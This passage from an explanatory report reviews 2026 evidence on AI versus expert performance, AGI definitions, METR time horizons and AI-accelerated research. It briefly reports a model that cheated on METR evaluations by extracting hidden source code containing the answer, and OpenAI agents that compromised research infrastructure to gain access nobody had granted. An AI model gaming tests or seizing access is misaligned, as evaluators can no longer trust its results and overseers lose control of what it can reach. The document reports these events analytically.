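| Share of workers with degrees | 9.1 points |
| All three | 8.0 points |

Interest rates explain almost none of the gap, remote work explains about a seventh, and education explains much more. With all three held constant, the remaining gap is no longer statistically distinguishable from zero, but it is also compatible with the full 17.9 points.

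The education result has two possible explanations. If graduates are struggling for reasons unrelated to AI, the original figure exaggerates AI's effect. But if AI is replacing the kind of knowledge that people learn from courses and textbooks, holding education constant removes part of that effect. The researchers found a similar divergence in occupations that do not require a degree, which is evidence against the first explanation.

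Other evidence suggests that AI played a role but doesn't prove it. The researchers used Anthropic's data on whether people in each occupation mostly had its Claude models do tasks for them or used the models to assist their own work. Young workers' employment fell in occupations where having Claude do tasks was common. Employment of workers over 40 grew slightly faster where people commonly used Claude to assist their work. AI looks like a substitute for beginners in some occupations and a complement to experienced workers in others.

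However, exposed and less exposed occupations were already on different paths before ChatGPT, especially during the pandemic. The gap is also larger in this payroll sample than in national surveys. When firms hire less for any reason, people looking for their first job suffer most, so the lack of a gap among older workers does not rule out causes other than AI. Brynjolfsson and colleagues describe their findings as early indicators rather than estimates of what AI caused.

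### Skill without the tool

Professional Go players kept much of what they had learned from computers when they played unaided. The support centre offers similar evidence from ordinary work, because its assistant sometimes broke down. *The Economics of Generative AI*, from the National Bureau of Economic Research, uses these outages as a natural test of whether the tool had eroded workers' skills. During outages, agents who had used the assistant were still more productive than before they got it. Beginners improve with practice anyway, but the gains were largest among agents who had followed the assistant's advice most closely, which suggests that they had learned from it.

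By contrast, students with unrestricted access to GPT-4 learned less in a study by Hamsa Bastani and colleagues, which *Verified, not generated* describes. The difference may be that support agents still read each suggestion, decided whether it suited the customer and saw the customer's reply, while students could copy answers without working through the problems.

Programmers who hand whole tasks to agents may be more like the students. Some developers' refusal to work without AI in METR's second trial does not prove this, since people can dislike doing something slowly and still remember how to do it. A better test would be to give experienced professionals the tool for some months, take it away for a while, and compare them with colleagues who had never had it.

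Even if individuals keep their skills, a workplace may produce less new expertise. At the support centre, the best agents followed the assistant more closely over time, which slightly lowered the quality of their conversations. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that if these agents contribute fewer replies of their own, later versions of the tool may be worse at solving new problems. Firms that hire fewer beginners will also have fewer experienced workers in ten years, unless they recruit them from firms that kept training people.

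## Tasks on which the computer alone is compared with the assisted expert, 2024–2026

The workplace studies rarely tested a language model working alone, because nobody could give it a support agent's or a programmer's whole job. Researchers can test a model alone on shorter tasks that have an agreed scoring method. On some of these tasks, the model alone does at least as well as an expert who uses it, and on others it beats experts who work without it.

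### Diagnosis and treatment

Goh, Gallo and colleagues (2024), in *Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning*, asked 50 American doctors to work through written cases. Half could use GPT-4, an OpenAI model. All could use their ordinary sources, which included Google and the medical reference site UpToDate, according to Medical Economics' *Can artificial intelligence contribute to improved clinical reasoning*. The trial therefore measured what GPT-4 added to the tools doctors already had.

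Doctors had a median score of 76% with GPT-4 and 74% without it, a difference that could easily be due to chance. GPT-4 alone scored 16 points higher than the doctors without it, with a plausible range of 2 to 30 points. Goh and colleagues concluded that both doctors and their tools would have to develop before working together improved results.

However, GPT-4 relied on people's work even when it was tested alone. Someone had examined each patient and decided which findings to write down. The researchers had also worked on the wording of GPT-4's instructions, while the doctors had no training in how to use the model. Everyone in the trial received the same written findings, so the trial could not measure the value of collecting them.

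A doctor also has to decide which tests to order, how to treat the patient and how much risk to accept. *GPT-4 assistance for improvement of physician performance on patient care tasks* describes a trial of these decisions with 92 practising doctors and five written cases based on real patients. The doctors received the information in stages, as they would in a clinic. Those with GPT-4 took about two minutes longer per case but scored 6.5 points higher than those without, so the model did amplify them here. They scored about the same as GPT-4 alone, but the result doesn't rule out a difference of several points in either direction.

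Experts decided what a good answer would contain when they wrote the marking scheme, before the trial began. That settled much of the judgement involved in weighing risks, the part of medicine where doctors seem likely to add most.

Studies with real patients have usually kept a clinician in charge. In 2025 Robert Korom and colleagues compared nearly 40,000 visits to 15 clinics in Nairobi, where some clinicians had an OpenAI model that read their notes and flagged possible mistakes. Doctors who reviewed a sample of the records found that clinicians with the tool made 16% fewer diagnostic errors and 13% fewer treatment errors than those without it. Their patients did not report noticeably better recoveries. OpenAI took part in the study. The study did not test the model without a clinician, so it is evidence only of amplification.

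### Persuasion

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) reports four experiments with 6,923 people. In the first three, each person rated a British policy proposal from 0 to 100, discussed it in a text chat for about 14 minutes, and rated it again. The researchers did not tell people whether they were chatting with a person or an AI. The table gives the average shift towards the proposal, compared with that of people who chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics.

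| Persuader | Preparation and rewards | Shift (points) |
|---|---|---|
| Members of the public | £12 an hour, £10 bonus for the top tenth | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | £140 an hour, a week's notice, prizes up to £1,000 | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of a persuasion tournament | £24 an hour, three hours' practice, same prizes | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters, including four world champions | £30 an hour, eight hours' paid research, choice of issues, same prizes | 8.3 |
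| AI | Instructions to persuade by giving information | about 12.9 |

The researchers then tried to close the gap by giving 43 of the debaters eight hours with a tool that let them practise against the AI and see what it would have written at any point in their earlier chats. The debaters improved by one point, which could be chance, and the AI still led by about four.

Slowing the AI down worked better. When the researchers held it to roughly the debaters' length and speed, the coached debaters tied with it. At full speed, it wrote 294 words almost instantly, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54. The slower AI made about 12 checkable claims per conversation instead of 37, and across all the groups, the number of claims correlated closely with the amount of persuasion. Inaccurate claims were associated with about as much persuasion as accurate ones. Most of the AI's lead therefore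 seems to come from how much it can write in a few minutes rather than from a better understanding of the audience.

In the last experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Canvassers from a firm that had spent seven years raising money for the charity increased the average gift by 6.6 pence, while the AI increased it by 21.3 pence. When the researchers offered a new bonus about four and a half months later, they could not detect an effect from either. The effects on political opinions had also faded after five to ten months, from 12.9 points to 1.9 for the AI and from 7.3 to 0.4 for people.

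People chose the cause and the audience, and they wrote the AI's instructions using earlier research on what persuades. The experiments did not vary any of these. No condition paired a person with an AI, because the researchers disabled pasting to keep AI-written text out of the human messages. A canvasser who edited an AI's drafts might beat the AI or might only slow it down. The results apply only to strangers exchanging text, and a friend or a family doctor might do better.

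### Forecasting

Metaculus (2026), a website where people predict events, announced in February that professional forecasters were still ahead of AI. It projected that AI would overtake its ordinary users by April and the professionals by mid-2027. On 5 September an AI won the site's seasonal tournament, the Metaculus Cup, for the first time. According to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*, AI systems also came second and fifth among hundreds of entrants. The questions covered events over about four months, such as the price of crude oil and the spread of a hantavirus outbreak. Jeffrey Liang, who built the winning system, estimated he spent less than 150 hours and a couple of thousand dollars on it.

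The human entrants shared a prize of only $5,000 and were not necessarily the best forecasters. The scoring also rewarded whoever stayed closest to the truth for longest, which favors software that can read the news all day over volunteers with jobs. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026), by a forecaster who works with the AI company Preseen, compares such wins to exhibition results. A July analysis by the Forecasting Research Institute provides better evidence. It suggested that AI had matched *superforecasters*, the people with the best records, on a regularly updated set of questions.

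Work may shift from experts to computers even if the computers only match them, because computers can be cheaper and faster. A forecast from superforecasters can cost more than $10,000 and take a week, while one AI company charges a few dollars and takes ten minutes.

Many of the people in these comparisons already use AI for research, so the tournament partly compared AI alone with assisted experts. Nobody recorded who had used which tools, so the results cannot show how much the assistance helped.

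People also wrote the questions, with exact rules for deciding the answers. Decision-makers often need answers to harder questions, such as how a new law would change the crime rate. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that AI did much worse on such "if" questions when the institute tested it about a year earlier. The specialists its author spoke to thought AI was still behind the top superforecasters on these questions. Forecasts over several years are also largely untested. AI may take over writing the questions, though. Toby Shevlane, a co-founder of the forecasting company Mantic, says in Hürriyet Daily News' *Startups are betting on AI to predict the future* that the most advanced systems now write their own. He sells such a system, and nobody has yet compared its questions with an expert's.

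### Open problems in mathematics

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) tested five AI systems on 68 conjectures that the mathematician Paul Erdős posed or studied and that were still open in August 2026. Thomas Bloom, who runs a website cataloguing Erdős's problems, chose them from 652 for difficulty and interest. Each system had one attempt per conjecture, with limits of $300 and 72 hours. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra scored 3% (2 of the 68).

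That figure depends heavily on the budget. By 29 October, Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Erdős* (2026) listed 17 of the 68 problems as solved, many of them in a release of more than 700 proofs by OpenAI, which was not limited to $300 a problem. The 3% also can't be compared with an expert score, because no mathematicians attempted the same set under the same limits. The only evidence of human performance is that nobody had solved these problems before August.

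The systems had to write their proofs in Lean, a language that lets software check every step, so people did not have to check the proofs. They still chose the problems and made sure that each Lean statement matched the original question. Most of the statements came from an existing library. Software translated the remaining problems into Lean, and Bloom reviewed each translation. As SiliconANGLE (2026) notes, someone also has to judge whether a result matters. Lean also does not check whether a result is new. In October 2025 an OpenAI vice president claimed that GPT-5 had solved ten open Erdős problems, but it had found solutions that mathematicians had already published.

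Company announcements are harder to interpret than Epoch AI's test because companies can choose which attempts to publicise, while the test counts every failure on a list of problems chosen in advance. OpenAI's Noam Brown acknowledged that the company had failed on other major problems, but according to eWeek's *OpenAI’s New Astra Model Made 10 Math Advances*, OpenAI did not reveal how many, or how much guidance people had given.

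In late November the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz reported a much bigger result in *AI #196*. He wrote that Claude and the mathematician Levent Alpoge had proved the Riemann hypothesis, a famous problem about prime numbers, and that Anthropic had used Claude to cut the Lean proof from 17.4 million lines to 76,000. His brief account does not separate Alpoge's contribution from Claude's, so even if the proof stands, it is not evidence about AI working alone. Nobody could have checked 17.4 million lines by reading them, but a person could still check the statement of the problem, which takes only a few lines.

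### Research with and without a score

Most research has no equivalent of Lean. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central question of each of two unpublished papers about AI, along with six days and thousands of dollars of computing. The agents did all the engineering without human help but made no substantial progress on the questions. The papers' original authors graded both attempts and rejected them.

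Two papers are a very small sample. The graders may have undervalued approaches unlike their own, although they knew the problems better than any outside reviewer would. People supplied the questions and judged the results, and the study did not test whether agents could have found questions worth asking.

Agents built on the same model, Claude Opus 4.8, did much better when they had a score to improve. In *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, Chen Yueh-Han and colleagues (2026) had agents retrain language models to reduce ten problems, such as deceiving or flattering users. The agents found methods that worked for these problems, and the methods also helped on tests the researchers had held back and on models up to 4.7 times as large.

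The researchers chose these problems partly because public tests for them already existed. An agent could try a change and keep it if the score improved, much as in Ashby's intelligence amplifier. The study is therefore good evidence that agents can find methods, but people chose what to measure.

Some results in biology can also be checked quickly. Anthropic used Claude models to design small proteins that bind to a chosen target, and it claims the models beat human experts on some targets. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic says Claude designed working protein binders*, people supplied a long set of instructions, internet access and up to 12,500 hours of chip time in a 48-hour session, equivalent to about 260 expensive chips running continuously. The comparison means little unless the experts had similar resources. In *Claude accelerates protein design*, Anthropic acknowledges that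 most discoveries made with AI so far have been in areas where people can verify results relatively quickly.

### The disputed enzyme

On 23 September 2026 Anthropic announced that Claude had discovered an enzyme system in viruses that infect bacteria, "with only high-level direction from our scientists". According to Scripps News' *Anthropic’s ‘Claude-led’ CRISPR-like discovery is sparking controversy*, biologists at the company asked for interesting new examples of reverse transcriptases, enzymes that copy RNA into DNA. In 21 hours, 950 agents searched a huge collection of DNA sequences and picked out 3,500 candidates. One agent reported a repeating pattern of DNA beside the gene for an unusual enzyme. The pattern resembles CRISPR, the bacterial system behind a common gene-editing tool, but nobody has shown that the new system edits genes.

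Days later Mario Rodríguez Mestre, a biologist at the University of Copenhagen, said he and his colleagues had studied the same system for four years. He had shared drafts of his dissertation and an unpublished paper about it with Claude.

His complaint raises two questions, the first of which is whether the system was already known. Anthropic said it knew of no published description. NDTV's *Did AI Discover A New Gene-Editing Tool?* notes that the company acknowledged earlier research on the enzyme and claimed credit only for spotting the pattern beside it. Mestre says his group had found the pattern more than a year before. Another biologist, Seth Shipman, told the New York Times that he had discussed these systems with Mestre for years and that many researchers knew about them. Specialists therefore probably found the system first, even if they had not published it.

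The other question is whether Claude found it independently. *Did Anthropic’s artificial intelligence really make a scientific discovery on its own?* (2026), a New York Times report reprinted in the Irish Times, quotes Anthropic as saying that it did not train Claude on users' conversations and that its biologists could not see them. Mestre finds the resemblance striking, partly because Claude and his own group used the same 2022 experiment as evidence. But the data were available to anyone, and two groups looking for active virus genes could easily have made the same choice.

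Mestre says he cannot show that Anthropic took his work. He thinks it more plausible that the search relied on more human knowledge and direction than the word "autonomous" suggests. The known facts give this some support. The biologists supplied five example enzymes as a starting point and later did the laboratory tests. Ilya Finkelstein, a molecular biologist at the University of Texas, points out that four of the report's six authors are senior specialists.

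Anthropic did not publish the exact prompts, and nobody ran the same search without the specialists, so the size of their contribution is unknown. A full record of the prompts and the agents' actions would help settle this. Anthropic could also repeat the search without the five examples, or with a model whose training ended before Mestre shared his drafts. If the older model also found the system, the drafts were not necessary. A failure would be weaker evidence, because an older model might be worse at searching.

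### Why a higher score is not better judgement

Before researchers can score a task, they have to decide what the question is, what information is available and what counts as a good answer. Experts at work often have to decide these things themselves, so a computer that outperforms an assisted expert on the scored task may not do so on the whole job.

Suppose a doctor gets the decisive facts from 90% of patients and diagnoses 75% of those cases correctly, which gives 67.5% overall. A model diagnoses 92% of cases correctly from complete notes but gets the facts from only 70% of patients, so its overall rate is 64.4%. The model scores 17 points higher than the doctor on the written test but does worse in the clinic. If it could get the facts from just 74% of patients, it would overtake the doctor there while still being much worse at interviewing.

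This defence of human judgement becomes weaker as researchers test longer tasks, which include more of the steps that short tasks leave to people. For example, a written medical case supplies the evidence a doctor needs, while a forecasting system has to find its own. Kirgis and colleagues had agents plan and run a whole project, and the agents failed. That failure is better evidence of a human advantage than any argument about what short tests omit. If the agents had succeeded, the choice of question would have been the only part of that project left untested.

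*Tetlock Among the Machines* adds another reason for doubt. Its author had expected AI to struggle at forecasting because it lacks people's experience of how things tend to go. He now thinks forecasters often rely on judgement because a proper analysis would take too long. An AI that can do a week's research in half an hour has less need to rely on judgement. If he is right, some of what looks like judgement is a substitute for calculation, as the prediction studies had already suggested about professional expertise.

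Researchers could measure how much people contribute by choosing the questions. They could give the same agents questions chosen by leading specialists, by students and by the agents themselves, then ask judges who did not know the source to rate the results. If the specialists' questions led to much better work, the difference would measure the value of their judgement. If the agents' own questions led to equally good work, it would be hard to argue that people were still needed to choose them.

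Even then, a hospital may want a named doctor to answer for each treatment, and patients may insist on it, but this does not mean that the doctor's involvement improves the treatment.

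## How far systems stood from human-level and superhuman intelligence in late 2026

A computer can beat experts at persuasion or at a set of forecasting questions and still be unable to do most of their other work, so no single contest can establish human-level intelligence.

### Has AGI arrived?

In September 2026, after OpenAI released GPT-6 Astra, Jensen Huang, the head of the chipmaker Nvidia, said that "AGI has arrived". OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, said, "For me personally, I do think we're there." AGI Society's *Evaluating Recent Claims of AGI* (2026) points out that neither man gave a definition or a test, and that researchers have no generally accepted test for AGI.

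The Forecasting Research Institute (2026), in *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines*, uses a demanding definition that requires a system to outperform a professional at the 90th percentile in every mainly non-physical occupation. Demis Hassabis, who runs Google DeepMind, defines AGI as the full range of human cognitive abilities, according to The Free Press Journal's *'It's Soon'*.

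Suppose a system outperforms the top tenth of professionals in 90 of 100 non-physical occupations, matches ordinary skilled workers in 8, and fails in the other 2 because it cannot learn from one month's work to the next.

| Definition | Does the system qualify? |
|---|---|
| Matches skilled people at nearly all cognitive tasks | Yes, if 98 occupations in 100 count as nearly all |
| OpenAI: outperforms people at most economically valuable work | Only if physical work is a small enough share of the total |
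| Forecasting Research Institute: beats the 90th percentile in every non-physical occupation | No, because of 10 occupations |
| Hassabis: has the full range of human cognitive abilities | No, because it cannot learn on the job |

The systems of late 2026 almost certainly met none of these definitions. AI companies badly want to automate their own research, yet OpenAI's agents completed only 46% of the company's research tasks that would take a person two to four hours. Hassabis said in October that AGI would arrive in 2028 or 2029. In April, he had said that AI still lacked continuous learning from experience, reliable memory and consistent reasoning, according to Tom's Guide's *Google's AI chief says human-level AI could arrive by 2028*.

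Hassabis has also proposed an "Einstein Test", in which developers train a system only on knowledge available up to 1911 and see whether it derives general relativity, as Einstein did in 1915. Almost no physicist could pass it, so the test is closer to a measure of superhuman intelligence.

### Games without instructions

ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can master unfamiliar tasks. The system enters a series of small game-like environments with no written instructions. It has to explore, work out the goal and the rules, and plan its actions. People can solve all the environments. When the foundation released the benchmark in March 2026, the best of the leading models scored 0.50%. In September, GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7%.

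That comparison uses the foundation's standard *harness*, the software that shows the model each situation and carries out its moves. The foundation also ran Astra with an adapter that keeps OpenAI's reasoning state from one request to the next, and Astra scored 99.9%. The model was the same, so the gain from 62.7% to 99.9% came from the adapter. Comparing 99.9% with March's 0.50% would mix the improvement in models with the effect of better memory. But 99.9% may be the more useful figure for someone who wants to know what the complete product can do.

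Astra also used fewer actions than the median person on 96% of levels, so it did not succeed by exhaustive trial and error. This is strong evidence that such systems can do more than repeat familiar patterns. The foundation cautions that a perfect score would not prove AGI, because the games have clear goals and give quick feedback. OpenAI reports that, on tests closer to office work, Astra scored 72.6% at using ordinary computer programs (OSWorld 2.0) and 57.9% at command-line tasks (Terminal-Bench 4.0).

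### Time horizons

METR's *time horizon* measures AI ability in units of human working time. Kwa and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, timed skilled people on a set of tasks, mostly in software, and had AI models attempt the same tasks. They fitted a curve to show how each model's success rate falls as tasks get longer. The 50% time horizon is the task length at which the model succeeds half the time. A model with a four-hour horizon may need only minutes to finish a task that takes a person four hours.

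Horizons shrink quickly when users need more reliability. Suppose an agent has a 50% horizon of 16 hours and is equally likely to make a fatal mistake in each hour's worth of work. It would then succeed 80% of the time on tasks of about 5 hours, 90% of the time on tasks of about 2.4 hours, and 99% of the time on tasks of about 14 minutes. The measured gap is slightly wider. METR put the 50% horizon of Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview at 16 hours or more and its 80% horizon at about 4 hours, according to Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*. An employer who cannot check every result would care most about the 99% horizon.

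The 50% horizon doubled about every seven months from 2019, and more recently about every four. But METR warned in May 2026 that its tasks could not reliably measure horizons above 16 hours. If a model completes nearly all the tasks, its success rate never falls to 50% on the tasks tested, so its horizon is a guess about how it would do on longer, untested ones.

Cheating also made models' abilities harder to measure. When METR (2026) tested OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol in June, the model exploited bugs or used forbidden methods more often than any public model METR had tested in the same way. In one task it extracted hidden source code that contained the expected answer. The model's estimated time horizon depended heavily on how METR detected and treated such attempts.

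Errors in the estimates of how long people take to do tasks affect the trend in time horizons less than they affect the horizons of individual models. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, reanalysed the data to allow for uncertainty in these estimates. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every version of the analysis, but a systematic error as large as the usual variation between people could make every horizon too long or too short by a factor of 2.3.

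Tasks that take people longer also aren't always much harder for AI. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the horizons of 26 AI systems on 228 tasks and found that tasks taking people 2 to 30 minutes were almost equally hard for AI, while beyond 30 minutes, longer tasks became steadily harder. Raising a horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases, so some of the earlier progress was easier than it looks on the graph.

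In November, METR added much longer and more open-ended tasks (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*). Some abilities were still growing exponentially, but models did worse at tasks that require judgement, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When asked to design new tests of AI, they produced none that METR's staff considered useful. They were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Developers can train a model on millions of programs or sums because software can check the answers, but nobody has an automatic check for whether a research idea is worth pursuing.

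### Sixteen minutes or sixteen hours?

Naam estimated horizons on real work from figures that OpenAI and Google published about their own staff's use of AI. At 80% success, he gets about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, after adjusting OpenAI's figure upwards to allow for impossible requests and faulty tools. The horizons predicted from benchmarks for the same models are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

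Benchmark tasks come with complete instructions and a clear test of success, while a researcher's request may be vague or depend on something a colleague said last week. METR timed generally skilled programmers, but a specialist who knows the code may finish up to ten times as fast. A task that METR rates at ten hours could take such a specialist at OpenAI one hour.

The real-work figures are uncertain too, because they depend on estimates of how long each task would have taken a person and whether the agent succeeded. Researchers may also give agents harder tasks as the models improve, which would hide some of the progress. Still, the discrepancy is large enough that a benchmark horizon is a poor guide to how long a company can leave an agent unsupervised.

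Naam's larger claim, that progress on real work is much slower than forecasters predicted, is less certain because the published series covers only months. Even if the time horizon on real work is 100 times shorter than on benchmarks, it would reach the current benchmark level in fewer than seven doublings. That would take a little over two years at one doubling every four months, or nearly seven years at one a year.

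### An index without a human mark

The Epoch Capabilities Index combines many benchmarks into a single score. AI models are rarely all tested on the same benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimates the difficulty of each benchmark and the ability of each model together. The best score has risen by about 14 points a year since late 2024. On OpenAI's internal version of the index, the rise has been 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to a report on the Russian technology site iXBT, *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026).

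Naam notes that each five-point rise in the index has corresponded to about one doubling of METR's 80% horizon. At 14 points a year, the horizon would double every 4.3 months, which is close to METR's own trend. This agreement offers only limited reassurance, because both measures rely on tasks whose answers researchers can check.

The index compares AI models with one another and has no point that represents a skilled person, so it cannot show how far the models are from human-level intelligence. Lewis (2026), in *General capability*, raises the deeper problem that no measure of AI ability has units of constant size, as temperature does with degrees Celsius. If a model gains 10 points one year and 20 the next, progress may have doubled, or points higher on the scale may each represent half as much ability. Any claim that progress has accelerated has to assume that the points are roughly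 equal.

### AI doing AI research

Good's 1965 argument for an intelligence explosion depends on machines designing better machines. AI companies have begun to publish figures on how much of that work AI does. Anthropic reported in September 2026 that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development, up from under 1% in February. People still supervised that work, and Anthropic used its own models to decide which work counted as led by Claude.

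The same month, OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) announced that the company had built an automated "research intern", a system that carries out well-defined research tasks under human direction, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days. Over the previous six months, agents had needed at least one human intervention on more than half of the four-to-eight-hour tasks they completed successfully. They did very little high-level planning, and people still set the priorities and judged which results to pursue.

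The company published stricter figures in November, in an update also called *Research acceleration*. Between March and October, the share of two-to-four-hour tasks that agents completed on their own rose from 23% to 46%, and the share for four-to-eight-hour tasks from 13% to 35%. The results varied greatly with the kind of work:

| Task at OpenAI | Completed without help |
|---|---|
| Monitoring a training run | 79% |
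| Answering technical questions | 72% |
| Launching a training run | 35% |
| Building environments to train and test models | 29% |
| Writing code that runs finished models for users | 25% |

iXBT reports that staff who worked on safety and on the later stages of training GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra said people had come up with all the main ideas. In *pretraining*, the first stage, a model learns to predict huge amounts of text. Some staff who worked on this stage had developed ideas jointly with an agent, and one said an agent had suggested important ones. Researchers thought they were still better than agents at choosing what to investigate, though one was not at all sure this would last.

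These figures suggest that AI greatly amplifies the work of AI researchers but cannot yet replace a whole research team. They also measure activity better than progress. The agents could run many more experiments without producing proportionally better models, just as programmers with AI wrote far more code but released only slightly more software.

### Is Anthropic improving twice as fast?

To measure AI's effect on the pace of AI R&D, METR spent 11 weeks examining Anthropic's internal data, including results from unreleased models, and published *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). Anthropic's version of the Epoch index had risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), METR's overall estimate was that progress on well-defined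 tasks had roughly doubled, but it thought anything from 1.3 to 3 times was possible. METR attributed perhaps 80% of the current acceleration to AI.

Outsiders cannot check that attribution. Anthropic had the right to remove confidential information from the report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR acknowledged that much of the removed evidence had several plausible interpretations. It also warned that progress may have been unusually slow in the years before October 2025, which would make the acceleration look larger than it was.

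METR was confident that faster growth in the computing power used to train models was not responsible for the acceleration. Rodriguez writes in *Is Anthropic on the cusp of RSI?* that METR thought hiring, new data or a research breakthrough might have started the acceleration but could not explain why it continued. Naam is less convinced. He points out that Anthropic was partly catching up with its competitors, and he cites the economists Alex Imas and Luis Garicano, who found that faster growth in spending and other inputs appears to explain much of the acceleration. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, accepts METR's conclusion but grants that someone looking only at public models could argue that progress jumped once, with Mythos, and otherwise kept its old pace.

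Cotra (2026), in *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now*, uses METR's estimate to work out how much faster researchers must be working. Progress comes from more computing power and better methods. If each used to contribute one unit a year, and computing power still does, doubling total progress from two units to four requires three units from methods. Finding better methods takes both researchers' labour and computing power for experiments. If these two inputs matter equally and the elasticity of substitution between them is 1, tripling the output of methods without more computing power for experiments requires 3² = 9 times as much labour.

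| Overall speed-up | Speed-up in methods | Speed-up in researchers' labour |
|---|---|---|
| 1.3 times | 1.6 times | 2.6 times |
| 2 times | 3 times | 9 times |
| 3 times | 5 times | 25 times |

Cotra, who works at METR but did not take part in the assessment, settles on about 10 times, because good ideas get harder to find as researchers use up the easy ones. Anthropic's staff estimated in informal polls that the newest model made them about 12 times as productive. The polls add little support for Cotra's figure, because METR considered them very weak evidence and programmers in its 2025 trial thought AI was speeding them up when it was slowing them down.

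The formula matters more. If labour and experiments were poorer substitutes, with an elasticity of 0.5, even unlimited labour could at most double the output of methods. Overall progress could then double only if something else had also improved, such as the supply of computing power for experiments. The elasticity for AI research is unknown, and the published part of METR's report does not establish it.

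Cunningham and colleagues concluded in September 2026 that the feedback loops in AI research were not yet self-sustaining, and METR's later findings do not contradict this. According to CNA's *Anthropic's models improving nearly twice as fast with help from AI*, researchers were using AI mainly as an assistant, and it could not yet make highly significant contributions on its own to the most important stages of training.

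A single year of progress at twice the old pace cannot tell us whether a loop is self-sustaining, because that year would look the same either way. If AI doubled the pace only once, three years, including the first, will bring six years' worth of progress at the old rate. If the pace doubles again each year, from two to four to eight times the old rate, the same three years will bring fourteen years' worth.

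### People with tools

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue that it is a mistake to compare AI with unaided people, because human ability has always depended on tools. People will have AI too, so an AI system would have to beat people who use AI before it could outcompete them. Narayanan and Kapoor also distinguish a system's capability from its power to change the world. A very capable system may have little power if people limit its access to money, machines and networks.

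Narayanan and Kapoor's argument about tools led them to predict that AI would not do meaningfully better than trained people, especially teams with simple software, at forecasting geopolitical events or persuading people to act against their own interests. Results from 2026 challenged this prediction. AI systems appeared to match superforecasters on one set of questions, and an AI raised about three times as much for charity as professional canvassers did. But the canvassers could not use AI, and the forecasting result did not compare AI with teams using AI. The prediction would be wrong if AI alone kept beating such teams by a meaningful margin over many questions.

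Events have also tested the distinction between capability and power. In July 2026, OpenAI discovered that its agents had compromised the company's research infrastructure and gained access nobody had given them, which is evidence that a capable system can increase its own power. OpenAI then shut down the affected service and restored it with tighter restrictions, so people still had ultimate control. An agent that kept its access despite determined efforts to revoke it would be much stronger evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor's position.

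### Doubts about the present approach

Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist, and Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks, doubt that today's methods will lead to human-level intelligence. Marcus argues that language models are unreliable outside familiar situations and need components that reason with explicit symbols. LeCun argues that predicting text does not give a system the understanding of the physical world that it needs to plan. In September 2026 he still described language models as the wrong path to human-level intelligence.

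Margondai, Rader and colleagues (2026) collect some evidence for the sceptics in *Faster AI, Uneven Frontier*. Children encounter fewer than 100 million words by age 13, while language models train on 1,000 to 10,000 times as many. Robots succeed at only 12% of real household tasks. Hassabis's list of missing abilities overlaps with the sceptics' complaints, though he thinks researchers will supply those abilities within about three years.

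A machine that learns inefficiently can still reach a high level, because developers can give it far more text than any child could read. Inefficient learning matters more in a new job, where there may be only a few examples to learn from. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose from 0.50% to 62.7% in six months, which counts against the claim that these systems cannot deal with novelty, although learning a small game is much easier than learning a profession.

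Marcus has said what would change his mind. He and the policy researcher Miles Brundage listed ten varied tasks and agreed that a system that could do eight of them would be strong evidence of general intelligence. Marcus cited the list when he rejected Huang's claim. LeCun's position is harder to test because leading systems already combine a language model with other methods, such as practice on tasks with checkable answers and software that stores memories. If one of these systems reached human level, he could credit the additions. A fair test would specify in advance which additions count. LeCun would be wrong if a system that was still mainly a language model learned an unfamiliar job over several months and planned reliably in the physical world.

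### Machines that speed up their own improvement

Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, wrote in *We Must Pace the Frontier* (September 2026) that AI had started to improve itself across the industry. He expected this self-improvement to accelerate, so he called for companies to slow down together.

Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, warns that AI-driven research could produce a surge of fundamental advances in pretraining "as soon as 2027", according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI Calls For Common AI Safety Limits*. His evidence comes from *log-perplexity*, which measures how badly a model predicts the next piece of text, so lower is better. GPT-4 scored about 0.91 on OpenAI's main test set. After OpenAI upgraded a model that scored about 0.76, the upgraded model began to solve long-standing mathematical problems one after another. A large gain in ability therefore accompanied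 a small improvement in prediction. If these figures are natural logarithms, as is usual, GPT-4 was as uncertain as someone choosing among 2.5 equally likely continuations, compared with 2.1 for the later model.

Pachocki thinks deep learning research may have a similar threshold, since researchers have often overlooked simple ideas for years. Mathematics is an imperfect precedent, because software can check a proof, while testing an idea for pretraining requires expensive experiments. Zvi points out in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* that log-perplexity barely changed between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although the later model was far more capable. The measure leaves out everything a model learns after pretraining.

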